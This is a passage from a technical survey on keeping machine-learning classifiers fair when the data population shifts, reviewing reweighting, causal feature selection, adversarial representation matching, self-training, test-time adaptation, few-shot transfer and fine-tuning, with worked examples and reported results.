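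Havaldar and colleagues again shifted the target data along the first principal component. On a reduced version of the Adult census data, their method had an error of 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for an ordinary neural network and 19.4% and 20.8% for two importance-weighting methods. Its equalized odds gap was 0.075. Most of the improvement came from the entropy term. Without it, the error was 23.8% and the gap was 0.131. Removing the term that compares the groups raised the gap only to 0.091, a change smaller than the standard deviation across runs (0.03).

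Rezaei and colleagues' method had an error of 33.6% on the same data and did poorly on the other data sets too. Havaldar and colleagues attribute this to the method's need to estimate densities. The conditions were also harder than in the original tests, which supplied 40% of each data set as unlabelled target cases, or about 750 people for the drug survey.

Havaldar and colleagues also study what they call asymmetric covariate shift, where one group's features change and the other's do not. Making the groups' representations alike in the target can then do harm, because the shifted group's target members end up in a region where nearly all labelled source cases belong to the other group, and the model classifies them by that group's pattern. Adding the entropy term reduced the gap on the drug data from 0.076 to 0.006 and the error from 35.9% to 31.9%. On the heart data, the gap fell only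 from 0.080 to 0.071.

The drug result may come from a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. Such a model would also have a tiny gap and a stable error, and the error here varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across 50 runs. Acceptance rates would show whether this happened.

### Choosing features by a causal graph

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) deals with a shift by leaving out the features that the shift affects. The designer draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and adds a node for the domain with arrows to whatever differs between source and target. In the paper's example, clinics predict flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Some clinics measure temperature themselves and others rely on patients' reports, so the domain has an arrow to temperature.

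The algorithm ranks every subset of features by its error on the source. It then takes the most accurate subset S for which the graph implies two conditions:

Pₜ(Y | S) = Pₛ(Y | S) and, for equalized odds, Pₜ(S | Y, A) = Pₛ(S | Y, A)

Finally, it trains a fair classifier on those features with Agarwal and colleagues' method, or returns "no solution" if no subset qualifies. The procedure needs no target data. For demographic parity and for equal true or false positive rates, Singh and colleagues prove that this classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier over all targets that satisfy the conditions.

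The conditions are strict. If S includes the sensitive attribute, together they generally require each group's base rate and feature distribution to be the same across domains, so once the algorithm has dropped the affected features, only group sizes can differ.

Singh and colleagues tested the approach on 24,852 hospital admissions, predicting acute kidney injury with sex as the sensitive attribute. They removed half the women from the source data and deleted the results of one blood test for half the target patients. Their algorithm produces a model that does not use that test. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits data with few positive cases. They measured unfairness by the largest difference between one sex's error rate and the overall rate.

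The ordinary model had an area of 0.626 and a violation of 0.040. Leaving out the blood test gave an area of 0.651 and a violation of 0.037, and adding a fairness constraint as well gave 0.645 and 0.019. The constraint alone, with the blood test still in the model, gave an area of 0.620 and the same violation of 0.019. Choosing features by the graph therefore improved accuracy in this experiment, while the reduction in unfairness came from the constraint.

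The graph mattered more in the simulated flu data. Under a strong shift, leaving out temperature preserved accuracy but increased unfairness unless the constraint was also added. Under a weak shift, leaving out temperature discarded useful information and made the model less accurate than it could have been.

The guarantee fails if the graph is wrong. Suppose the target domain adds an error of γ to one feature, but only for group 2. A model can then give both groups the same average prediction in the source but averages that differ by γ in the target. If the graph has an arrow from the domain to that feature, the algorithm finds no safe subset and returns "no solution", but if the designer forgets the arrow, the algorithm returns a model. Unlabelled target data could reveal this mistake for demographic parity, but the conditions for the other criteria involve target labels. Singh and colleagues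 therefore advise designers to omit an arrow only if they have good evidence for it, so that errors tend to produce "no solution" instead of an unfair model.

Data are often consistent with more than one graph. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, inferred a graph from the Adult data but could not determine the direction of some arrows, including the one between gender and occupation. They generated artificial data from two equally well-supported versions of the graph and trained models with some features removed. Dropping features usually widened the equal opportunity gap under one version, in one case by 0.15, but always narrowed it under the other, by up to 0.13. They did not test Singh and colleagues' algorithm, but their results show that the effect of removing a feature can depend heavily on an arrow that nobody can verify. In the same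 study, group thresholds of the kind Hardt and colleagues proposed also gave inconsistent results across similar data sets in most cases.

### What the constructed shifts leave untested

| Work | Extra information needed | Source of the shift | Assumption true by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kallus and Zhou | Unlabelled people or population figures | Past police stops | No |
| Coston and colleagues | Unlabelled target people | Income level; country | No |
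| Rezaei and colleagues | Unlabelled target people with groups | Resampling by features | Yes |
| Havaldar and colleagues | 50 unlabelled target people with groups | Resampling by features | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | A causal graph | Removing women and test results at random | Yes |

Sampling people by their features alone guarantees covariate shift. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the only results checked against true target labels come from shifts built this way. They provide little evidence about a lender whose applicants have also become less likely to repay at a given income.

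Some of the samples are also too small to measure fairness well. Forty per cent of the heart data is about 180 people. If the two sexes are equally common and half of each are positive, each TPR depends on about 45 people. If both true TPRs were 0.8, chance alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.07, close to the 0.071 and 0.080 that Havaldar and colleagues report with and without their entropy term.

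All of these training methods have settings that a designer without target labels cannot tune on the target. Rezaei and colleagues tuned theirs on data without a shift. Havaldar and colleagues used a different pair of settings for each data set, with λ₁ ranging from 0.005 to 1. On the Adult data, a poor choice of λ₂ raised their method's error from about 15% to 42%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that settings tuned on source data can make a model overconfident in the target. It also cites a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for new domains when every method followed the same tuning procedure. Neither work measured fairness, but tuning could similarly affect any of the comparisons above.

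## Experiments without target labels: matching representations and self-training

Reweighting can't represent a kind of person who never appears in the source. A hospital that replaces its scanners has this problem, because none of its labelled images look like the new ones. Two families of methods try to solve it by training a neural network on source and target data together. One gives the two populations similar representations inside the network. The other, self-training, has the model label the target cases and then learn from the labels it is most confident about.

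### Hiding the group and the domain

The matching methods use an encoder, a network that turns a person's features into a list of numbers called a representation. A classifier then predicts the label from the representation alone. LAFTR, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds an adversary, a second network trained to predict the person's group from the same representation. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, give its fairness loss as

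fairness loss = sum, over the four combinations of group and label, of the adversary's average error

Training adjusts the adversary to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it. The loss uses an average for each combination, so combinations with few examples count as much as those with many.

Hiding the group limits the fairness gap because the classifier's decisions can be used to guess the group. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of group 1's repayers and 60% of group 2's. An adversary could guess "group 1" for every accepted repayer and "group 2" for every rejected one. It would be wrong about 20% of group 1's repayers and 60% of group 2's. These error rates sum to 0.8, compared with 1 for random guessing, and the difference of 0.2 is the gap in true positive rates. If no adversary can beat random guessing among the repayers, that gap must be zero. The same argument applies to defaulters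 and false positive rates.

In practice, training shows only that one adversary failed. Gong, Lim and Inouye (2025) note in *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* that adversarial training is often unstable and sensitive to its settings, and they propose a matching method without an adversary. LAFTR's loss also needs true labels to sort people into the four combinations of group and label, so a designer without target labels can apply it only to the source.

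Domain-adversarial training has the same structure, but its adversary predicts whether a representation came from the source or the target, which requires no labels. It aims to shrink the divergence between the domains, one of the terms in the bounds described earlier.

### How matching can pair the wrong people

The lender's single feature shows one way that matching can fail. In group 2, 50% of source applicants and 38% of target applicants have x = 1. To match these two populations, an encoder that sees only x must give everyone the same representation, which discards the one useful feature.

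Richer data gives the encoder more freedom, which can do more harm. As explained earlier, matching populations with different base rates forces some errors, and these can all fall on one group. Suppose the features separate repayers from defaulters perfectly. In the source, half of the applicants in each group would repay. The encoder places these repayers in region R and the defaulters in region D. In the target, half of group 1 would still repay, but only 300 of 1,000 applicants in group 2 would. If the encoder hides both group and domain, half of each target group must land in R, as in the source. For group 2 that is 500 people, of whom at least 200 are defaulters. A classifier that accepts everyone in R then has a false positive rate of at least 200/700 = 0.29 for group 2, while the rate for group 1 can stay at zero.

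That is the best case, but the matching loss depends only on how many people land in each region, so it is just as low if 500 of group 2's 700 defaulters fill R and all 300 repayers land in D. The classifier would then reject every repayer in the group. Training on source labels discourages this only to the extent that target repayers resemble source repayers in their features. An and colleagues point out that matching reduces only part of the theoretical bound on target error. The rest, which is the error of the best single classifier for both domains, can stay the same or grow.

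### Matching domains and hiding sex together

Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, combine the two ideas for a target where the sensitive attribute is known but the labels are not. Their loss is

prediction loss on source + α × fairness loss on source + β × fairness loss on target + γ × distance between domains

The two fairness terms come from an adversary that predicts sex from the representation. Unlike LAFTR's adversary, it does not compare people with the same label, so its natural criterion is demographic parity. The last term is a sliced Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, one calculates it by projecting the representations onto a random line, sorting the points in each sample, averaging the distances between points of the same rank, and repeating this for many lines.

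Stan and Rostami split three standard data sets into sources and targets that differ in characteristics such as race, age and education. In the first Adult split, the source is white people with more than 12 years of education and the target is non-white people with less than 12. The table compares their method with an ordinary classifier trained on the source. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5.

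| Data set, and features that define the split | Balanced accuracy: ordinary | Adapted | Demographic parity gap: ordinary | Adapted | Equal opportunity gap: ordinary | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: race, education | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Adult: race, age | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Adult: age, education | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
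| COMPAS: age, prior offences | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS: race, age, prior offences | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| COMPAS: race, age, prior offences, charge | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German credit: employment | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German credit: credit history, employment (first split) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
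| German credit: credit history, employment (second split) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The demographic parity gap fell in eight of the nine splits. In the remaining split, both models accepted everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Stan and Rostami attribute this failure to the split's small size, since a distance between distributions is hard to estimate from few people.

Some of the small gaps come from models that have learned very little. The third Adult model has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means that its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by only 0.04, so it hardly distinguishes high earners from low earners. Adaptation was also not always needed for demographic parity. Agarwal and colleagues' method, trained only on the source, had gaps of 0.06 and 0.02 on the first two Adult splits. None of the competing methods used target data, so the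 results do not show how much of the benefit came from matching the domains and how much from hiding sex in the target.

Matching whole domains is also risky under these conditions. In the first Adult split, 47% of people in the source are high earners but only 9% in the target, so if the representations matched perfectly, the error rates in the two domains would add up to at least 0.38. The second target has only about 20 high-earning women, so its equal opportunity gap of 0.19 is very uncertain.

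### FairDA: labels without the sensitive attribute

FairDA, the method in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, also uses adversaries on both group and domain, but it assumes that the target has true labels and lacks only the sensitive attribute (scenario 2 in the earlier table), so it does not solve the lender's problem. On COMPAS, it trains on labelled data from half of the target's 4,397 people.

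FairDA has two encoders. The first learns from source data to predict the sensitive attribute, while an adversary pushes it towards representations that do not reveal the domain. It then estimates the attribute for everyone in the target population. The second encoder feeds a classifier trained on the target labels, while another adversary pushes it to hide the estimated attribute. The weights α and β set the strength of the two adversaries.

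A theorem gives conditions under which hiding an imperfect estimate also hides the true attribute. Suppose 80% of the people whom FairDA assigns to group 1 really belong to it, and so do 30% of those it assigns to group 2. If the true groups' acceptance rates are r₁ and r₂, the gap between the estimated groups is

(0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂) − (0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂) = 0.5 × (r₁ − r₂)

If the gap between the estimated groups is zero, the gap between the true groups is therefore also zero, but a remaining estimated gap of 0.02 would correspond to a true gap of 0.04.

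The calculation requires the estimation errors to be unrelated to the representation within each true group. The paper argues that this generally holds because the encoders are separate, but both take the same features as input. If one encoder infers sex mainly from occupation, equalising acceptance rates between the estimated groups mostly equalises them between occupations, and men and women in the same occupation could still be accepted at different rates.

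In the COMPAS experiment, the source was people under 24 and the target was everyone else. With sex as the sensitive attribute, FairDA reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.128 to 0.050 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.137 to 0.042, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 66.1%. With race, the parity gap fell from 0.141 to 0.085 and the opportunity gap from 0.143 to 0.096, while accuracy fell from 67.5% to 61.1%. Gains on the Adult data were smaller. When the source was people outside private employment and the target was private employees, the parity gap fell from 0.100 to 0.080 and the opportunity gap from 0.099 to 0.073.

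Much of the COMPAS improvement did not depend on domain adaptation. With the sex predictor trained on the source and applied to the target without the domain adversary, the gaps had already fallen to 0.062 and 0.077. Adding the adversary made a clear difference only to equal opportunity.

### Spreading labels within each combination

Self-training starts from pseudo-labels, a model's own confident predictions treated as true labels. The model then learns to give the same answer after a change to the input that should not affect the label, such as rotating a photograph. Correct labels can spread from source photographs to target ones if a chain of such changes connects them. An and colleagues were the first to use this approach to transfer fairness.

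They separate two kinds of shift. In a subpopulation shift, the same kinds of cases occur in both domains but in different proportions. In a domain shift, the target contains something absent from the source, such as images from a new scanner, so overlap fails. They prove that if a classifier has no equalized odds gap at any value of a background factor, such as scanner type, it still has none when the mix of values changes.

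The proof assumes the factor is independent of group and label. If one group's sick patients were more often scanned with new scanners, the groups' true positive rates could still differ, just as a different age mix changed a group's rate in the earlier disease example.

One test used computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with shape as the label, colour as the sensitive attribute and size as the background factor. A LAFTR model trained on the source stayed fair and accurate when the proportions of small and large objects changed. When the source had only small objects, the model did poorly on the target, and domain-adversarial training did not help.

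For domain shifts, An and colleagues rely on a property they call intra-group expansion. Two cases are neighbours if they have the same label and sensitive attribute and some transformations make them nearly identical. Expansion by a factor c means that the neighbours of any small set of cases with the same label and sensitive attribute make up at least c times the set's share of all such cases. With c = 4, any 5% of the photographs of white women would have neighbours making up at least 20% of all photographs of white women. A model that misclassified only that 5% would classify some photographs differently from their neighbours, so it would be inconsistent under the transformations.

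A model could also misclassify nearly everyone in a combination and be perfectly consistent. The theorem therefore starts with a teacher, an existing classifier that is right about more than two-thirds of each combination. It then trains a student to be as consistent as possible while disagreeing with the teacher on at most a share μ of any combination. If the teacher's error rates differ by at most γ between combinations, and R is the student's highest rate of inconsistency in any combination, then

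student's equalized odds gap ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

The gap here is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The value of c must exceed 3, and cannot be more than one divided by the teacher's highest error rate. With c = 4, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.1 and R = 0.02, the bound is

2/3 × (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 0.15

The teacher's gap is at most 0.05 in this example, so the theorem's bound on the student's gap is weaker than what was already known about the teacher. The bound on the student's error is 2/(c − 1) times the teacher's error plus 2c/(c − 1) times the student's overall inconsistency. If the teacher's error is 0.12, this gives about 0.13, which is no improvement either. With c = 6 and R = 0.005, the error bound falls to 0.06 and the gap bound to 0.07. The practical lesson is to reduce inconsistency in whichever combination has the most of it.

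Both bounds apply to an equal mixture of source and target, not to the target alone. A gap of 0.15 in the mixture could mean no gap in the source and a gap of 0.30 in the target. The theorem also assumes that the features determine both label and group. This is plausible for clear photographs, but it fails for the lender, whose repayers and defaulters often have the same value of x.

### From one set of faces to another

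The theorem requires a teacher that is fair in both domains, but no such teacher is available at the start. An and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore uses the model from the previous round of training as the teacher, so that teacher and student improve together. It applies LAFTR to the labelled source data and consistency training to unlabelled photographs from both domains, using only confident pseudo-labels.

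Ordinary consistency training averages over all photographs, so the largest groups of confidently pseudo-labelled photographs dominate. The new version sorts photographs by recorded race and pseudo-label, calculates a loss for each of the four combinations, and weights each loss in inverse proportion to the combination's number of confident pseudo-labels. If the numbers are 400, 400, 100 and 100, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The algorithm recalculates the weights during training.

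In the main experiment, models predicted gender, with race as a two-valued sensitive attribute. The source was UTKFace, with about 8,600 labelled training photographs, and the target was FairFace, with about 24,600 unlabelled ones from places such as Flickr, Twitter and newspapers. On the source, the LAFTR model had an accuracy of 93.2% and an equalized odds gap of 2.4 percentage points.

| Training, with LAFTR on the source | Target accuracy | Target equalized odds gap (points) |
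|---|---|---|
| Source only | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 74.3% | 8.3 |
| Ordinary self-training | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| Balanced self-training | 85.5% | 5.7 |
| Balanced, with equal fixed weights | 84.3% | 7.7 |
| Balanced, with a fixed teacher | 79.1% | 6.7 |
| Balanced, no consistency training on source | 82.5% | 8.2 |
| Balanced, no consistency training on target | 82.4% | 5.9 |
| Ordinary, cropping and flipping only | 77.1% | 6.6 |
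| Balanced, cropping and flipping only | 77.3% | 4.3 |

Self-training improved accuracy by more than nine points but hardly changed the fairness gap until the researchers balanced the loss. The standard deviation of the gap over five runs ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the gap's fall from 9.3 to 5.7 points is larger than the variation between runs. Measurements on the target photographs support the theorem's explanation, because the combinations with more consistent predictions also had higher accuracy.

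Updating the teacher mattered most for accuracy. With only cropping and flipping, balancing still reduced the gap, but accuracy rose just three points over the source-only model, because such mild changes connect fewer photographs. The main experiment left out three stronger transformations that had the largest target gaps when An and colleagues tested 14 one at a time. All three altered contrast or colour, which can change a person's apparent race.

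Domain-adversarial training did better when CFair, another fair-learning method, replaced LAFTR. Its gap was then 5.3 points, about the same as the 5.4 for balanced self-training with CFair, but its accuracy was only 74.6%, compared with 84.5% for self-training.

All of these adapted models used some target labels. For every method that trained on target data, An and colleagues chose the training round with the highest accuracy minus fairness gap on a labelled target validation set. The comparison between ordinary and balanced self-training is even-handed because both were selected this way, but a designer with no target labels could not do the same.

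The researchers also trained an income classifier on Californian census records and adapted it to other US states. Balancing improved fairness between men and women in most states, compared with both the unadapted model and ordinary self-training, and adaptation slightly improved accuracy. Good transformations are harder to find for census records than for photographs. Those tested here included changing a person's age within a limited range or replacing their place of birth, assuming that income would stay about the same. An and colleagues say that better ones would need more knowledge of how income is determined.

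### Evenness across classes

In a second face experiment, with 5,000 source photographs and about 52,900 target ones, balancing did not reduce the gap between races, which was 7.0 points with balanced self-training and 6.6 with ordinary self-training. But the variance in accuracy across the four combinations of race and gender fell by three-quarters. Since the racial gap had not shrunk, most of that fall must have come from the model becoming about as accurate on men as on women. Gender was the label in this task, so balancing made accuracy more even across classes.

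Several recent papers call this fairness too. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution*, study "category fairness" in object recognition. A standard domain-adversarial method averaged 68.0% accuracy but only 20.3% on its five worst categories. They gave more weight to categories that were rare among the target's pseudo-labels and pushed the model to predict those categories more often. Accuracy on the worst five rose to 26.8%, while the average barely changed, at 67.9%. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "fair" for a model that is equally sensitive to visual evidence shared by several classes.

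A model can be equally accurate on every class and still be less accurate for some groups of people. Suppose a gender classifier is correct for 95% of white people and 65% of Black people, with the same rates for men and women, and the two races are equally common. Its accuracy is 80% on both classes, but the equalized odds gap is 30 points. Zhang and colleagues note that uneven accuracy across classes can amount to discrimination when the classes correspond to sensitive attributes, which is not usually the case in lending or medicine.

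### Adapting a model while it is in use

The methods described so far need the source data and a batch of target data before deployment. Test-time adaptation instead updates a trained model as unlabelled cases arrive, without access to the source data. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), most such methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions, much as Havaldar and colleagues do during training. As a safeguard, these methods usually ignore cases above a fixed level of entropy. If a model is less certain about one group, this rule will exclude more of that group's members, and the updates will mostly reflect everyone else.

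A small drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop in accuracy on the worst group. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares methods on test images divided into groups. Tent, a standard entropy-minimising method, lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 91.7% and worst-group accuracy from 70.9% to 63.5%. The paper's own method instead raised them to 93.1% and 76.6%. Worst-group accuracy does not, however, measure a gap between groups of people.

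Sometimes it is better not to adapt. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) estimates how common each combination of label and group is in the test data and adjusts predictions to match. Its tests included predicting hair colour, with sex as the group, and detecting toxic comments, with mentions of minorities as the group. It used the full adjustment to maximise average accuracy. To maximise accuracy on the worst-off combination, it skipped the adjustment and kept a model trained as if all combinations were equally common, which did about as well as methods designed for that goal. Adjusting to the actual mix favours common combinations, which raises the average but can hurt rare ones.

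Video offers a different signal, because a person's gender does not change from one frame to the next. *Temporal Consistency based Test Time Adaptation*, a 2023 workshop paper by Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues, updates part of a gender classifier so that its predictions agree across frames, and reports smaller disparities between skin tones and ages.

Recent work often starts from vision-language models such as CLIP, which are trained to match images with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for bias only when a query is likely to produce a skewed mix of people, and adapt only for accuracy on other queries. This both reduced bias and improved accuracy on FairFace and UTKFace. But bias here means an uneven mix of people in the results, a notion closer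 to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

Kamalaruban, Kempton and colleagues (2026), in *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Fairness-Aware Test-Time Prompt Tuning*, describe a loss that combines two entropies. Updates lower the entropy of the model's label predictions and raise the entropy of its predictions of an attribute that should not matter. The aim is similar to LAFTR's, but the method does not use an adversary.

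Fairness gains from adjusting such models can be hard to confirm even when the population stays the same. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) found only weak evidence that fine-tuning CLIP on medical data improved a measure combining accuracy with evenness across groups, because results varied widely. In *Toward Fair and Accurate Cross-Domain Medical Image Segmentation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge that adaptation without labels brings limited improvements on medical images from new hospitals or scanners. Their own method asks experts to label selected target images.

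## Experiments with a few target labels: transfer losses, meta-learning and fine-tuning

The obvious way to use a few target labels is to adjust the source model with them. Lan and Huan (2017) warned in *Discriminatory Transfer* that this can make a model more accurate on the target but less fair. Later methods add a fairness term to the adjustment or change the mix of examples used for it.

### Discriminatory transfer

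Lan and Huan's main experiments use a linear model. If w′ stands for the weights learned on the source and w for the new ones, training minimises

average squared error on target examples + λ × squared distance between w and w′

At λ = 0 the model uses only the target examples, and at a very large λ it nearly matches the source model. Suppose the source weight on income is 2, the target examples alone would give a weight of 1, and the average squared income is 1 after rescaling. Then λ = 1 gives a weight of 1.5. With few target examples, keeping the weights close to the source reduces noise, which often improves accuracy.

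The data described 1,994 US communities. The label was a high crime rate, and the two groups were African American communities and all others. Lan and Huan divided the communities into source and target in four ways, for example by median house income, and trained on a tenth of the target communities (fewer than 200). They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, which is 1 under equal opportunity. When they raised λ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in the income split, accuracy rose and fairness fell. They found the same pattern in the other three splits and when they trained the two models together.

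The source model in the income experiment was unfair, with a ratio of 0.29. Lan and Huan repeated the test with a source model whose ratio was 0.98. Accuracy still rose while fairness fell over part of the range of λ, so a fair source model does not prevent the problem. At slightly higher values of λ, fairness recovered and accuracy continued to rise.

They do not establish the cause, but suggest that the pull towards the source may rule out some fair models. Another possible explanation is that the models trained on little data were fair mainly because they were inaccurate. The source model with a ratio of 0.98 was only 61% accurate, compared with 80% for the one with a ratio of 0.29. If transfer makes a noisy model better at predicting crime, it could expose a gap that the noise had hidden.

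### A loss with fairness and transfer terms

Schumann and colleagues turned their bound on the target's fairness gap into a training loss:

prediction loss + α × fairness loss + β × transfer loss

Their criterion is the gap in false positive rates (FPR) between the two groups, so the last two terms use only people whose true label is negative. The fairness loss is small when the two groups' negatives get similar predictions, and the transfer loss is small when source and target negatives get similar predictions.

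In one version, adversaries try to guess a person's group or domain. For the experiments, Schumann and colleagues chose a more stable penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. It compares two samples of predictions:

average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The result is close to zero when the samples have the same distribution.

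This version of the transfer loss pools equal numbers from the two groups, which can hide a gap between them. Suppose both groups have an FPR of 0.1 in the source, but in the target one group has an FPR of 0.2 and the other has 0. The pooled rate is 0.1 in both domains, so comparing pooled rates shows no difference. Detecting the gap still requires a fairness loss on target data.

Schumann and colleagues tested the loss on the Adult and COMPAS data with 1,000 source examples per group and between 50 and 1,000 target examples per group. The table gives the target's FPR gap, averaged over 30 runs.

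| Data set, source and target attribute | Terms in the loss | 50 per group | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex to race | Target fairness | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| | Source and target fairness | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| | Both, plus transfer | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Adult, race to sex | Target fairness | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| | Source and target fairness | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
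| | Both, plus transfer | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| COMPAS, sex to race | Target fairness | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| | Source and target fairness | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| | Both, plus transfer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | Target fairness | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| | Source and target fairness | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| | Both, plus transfer | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

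The full loss had the smallest gap in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and it helped most when target data was scarce. In the race-to-sex test on Adult with 50 examples per group, it reduced the gap to 0.008, compared with 0.035 for target data alone. With 1,000 per group, the two gaps were almost equal, at 0.020 and 0.021. Much of the benefit came from adding the source fairness loss. In the sex-to-race test on COMPAS with 50 examples, this alone reduced the gap from 0.041 to 0.009.

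Using only the source fairness loss gave gaps of 0.038, 0.061, 0.027 and 0.040 in the four tests. In the sex-to-race test on COMPAS, this was better than using 500 target examples per group without source data. Schumann and colleagues call this natural transfer, since making a model fairer between the sexes can also make it fairer between races.

In these experiments, "source" and "target" are different sensitive attributes in the same data set (scenario 5 in the earlier table), not different populations. The results therefore show that data on one attribute can help with another, but not that the loss would help a lender whose applicants have changed.

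The figures are also the smallest gaps achieved at any weight on the added terms. A designer would have to find the best weight without a large labelled test set. A classifier can also easily achieve a low FPR gap by labelling nearly everyone negative, so the gap needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the sex-to-race test on Adult with 50 examples, the gap was 0.020 (standard deviation 0.016) with the transfer loss and 0.032 (standard deviation 0.020) without it. Averaging over 30 runs makes the comparison more precise, but a designer who trains once with each method could easily find a larger gap with the transfer loss.

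### Fair-MAML: learning to adapt from ten examples

A designer may have data from many related populations; for example, a lender may already operate in 25 states. Meta-learning uses these data to find a starting model that adapts quickly to a new population. In *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019) add a fairness penalty R to MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning).

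For each training population, the algorithm draws K labelled examples and takes one step from the shared starting weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α × gradient of [loss(θ) + γ × R(θ)]

This is the inner update. The algorithm then draws K new examples from the same population and measures the loss and penalty of the adjusted weights θ′. The outer update changes the starting weights to reduce the total over all populations:

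θ ← θ − β × gradient of the sum of [loss(θ′) + γ × R(θ′)]

The outer update depends on how the model performs after the inner update, so it moves the starting weights towards values that K examples can quickly improve. In a new population, the designer needs to run only the inner update.

The penalty does not measure a fairness gap. For equal opportunity it is

R = 1 − average predicted probability of a positive label among the protected group's positives

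Suppose a model's TPR is 0.9 for the protected group and 0.7 for the other. If we treat these rates as average probabilities, the penalty is 0.1. A model with a TPR of 0.7 for both groups has a penalty of 0.3, although its gap is zero. Slack and colleagues chose this form to raise the protected group's rate without lowering the other group's. It is also quick to compute, which matters because the outer update requires second derivatives.

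They tested Fair-MAML on the same crime data that Lan and Huan used, treating each state as a separate population. They trained on 25 states and adapted to five others using 10 labelled communities from each. Fair-MAML traded off accuracy and fairness better than an ordinary pretrained network with the same penalty. LAFTR, the adversarial method described earlier, gave no useful results with 10 examples. It needed 30 for reasonable results and 50 to match Fair-MAML.

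The fairness measurements are imprecise because some test states may have had only 10 communities left for evaluation. If a quarter of these were protected and truly positive, the protected group's TPR would depend on two or three communities.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether one adapted model would stay fair if the data changed. On one state's test data, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates was 87% and accuracy was 69%. They created 2,000 versions of this data by shifting the averages of features such as poverty and police numbers. In 966 of them, the ratio did not meet the four-fifths rule. The shifts were artificial and often large, but the result suggests that adapting a model with ten labels from a state does not protect against later changes there.

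*Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (2025) keeps the two-step structure but replaces the one-sided penalty with an equalized odds loss in the inner update. It also softens the training labels, because learning from a few noisy examples can make a model overconfident.

### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

Most designers who work with images start from a network trained on a large general data set and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of their own. They can update the whole network or retrain only the last layer.

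Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a linear model why fine-tuning may leave a bias in place. Each labelled example changes the weights in proportion to

(label − predicted probability) × features

If a feature is zero in every target example, its weight never changes. With fewer target examples than features, the target data cannot correct the weight of at least one combination of features.

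Their experiment with faces fits this explanation. They trained a network to classify celebrities as old or young, using photographs in which old men and young women were over-represented. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women. The new model was still more likely to classify men as old, whether they had retrained the last layer or the whole network. The fine-tuning data contained no men, so training on it barely penalised the model for associating men with old age. Adding men to make a fully balanced set did not remove the bias when only the last layer was retrained.

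Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained whole networks and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They took a network pretrained to recognise gender and networks pretrained on other tasks, and fine-tuned each on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect 11 attributes, such as earrings. The gender-trained network's gap in false positive rate between women and men was no larger than the others' for seven attributes, but it was larger for the remaining four. This extra bias faded as they added labelled photographs, though the number needed ranged from about 512 for earrings to about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

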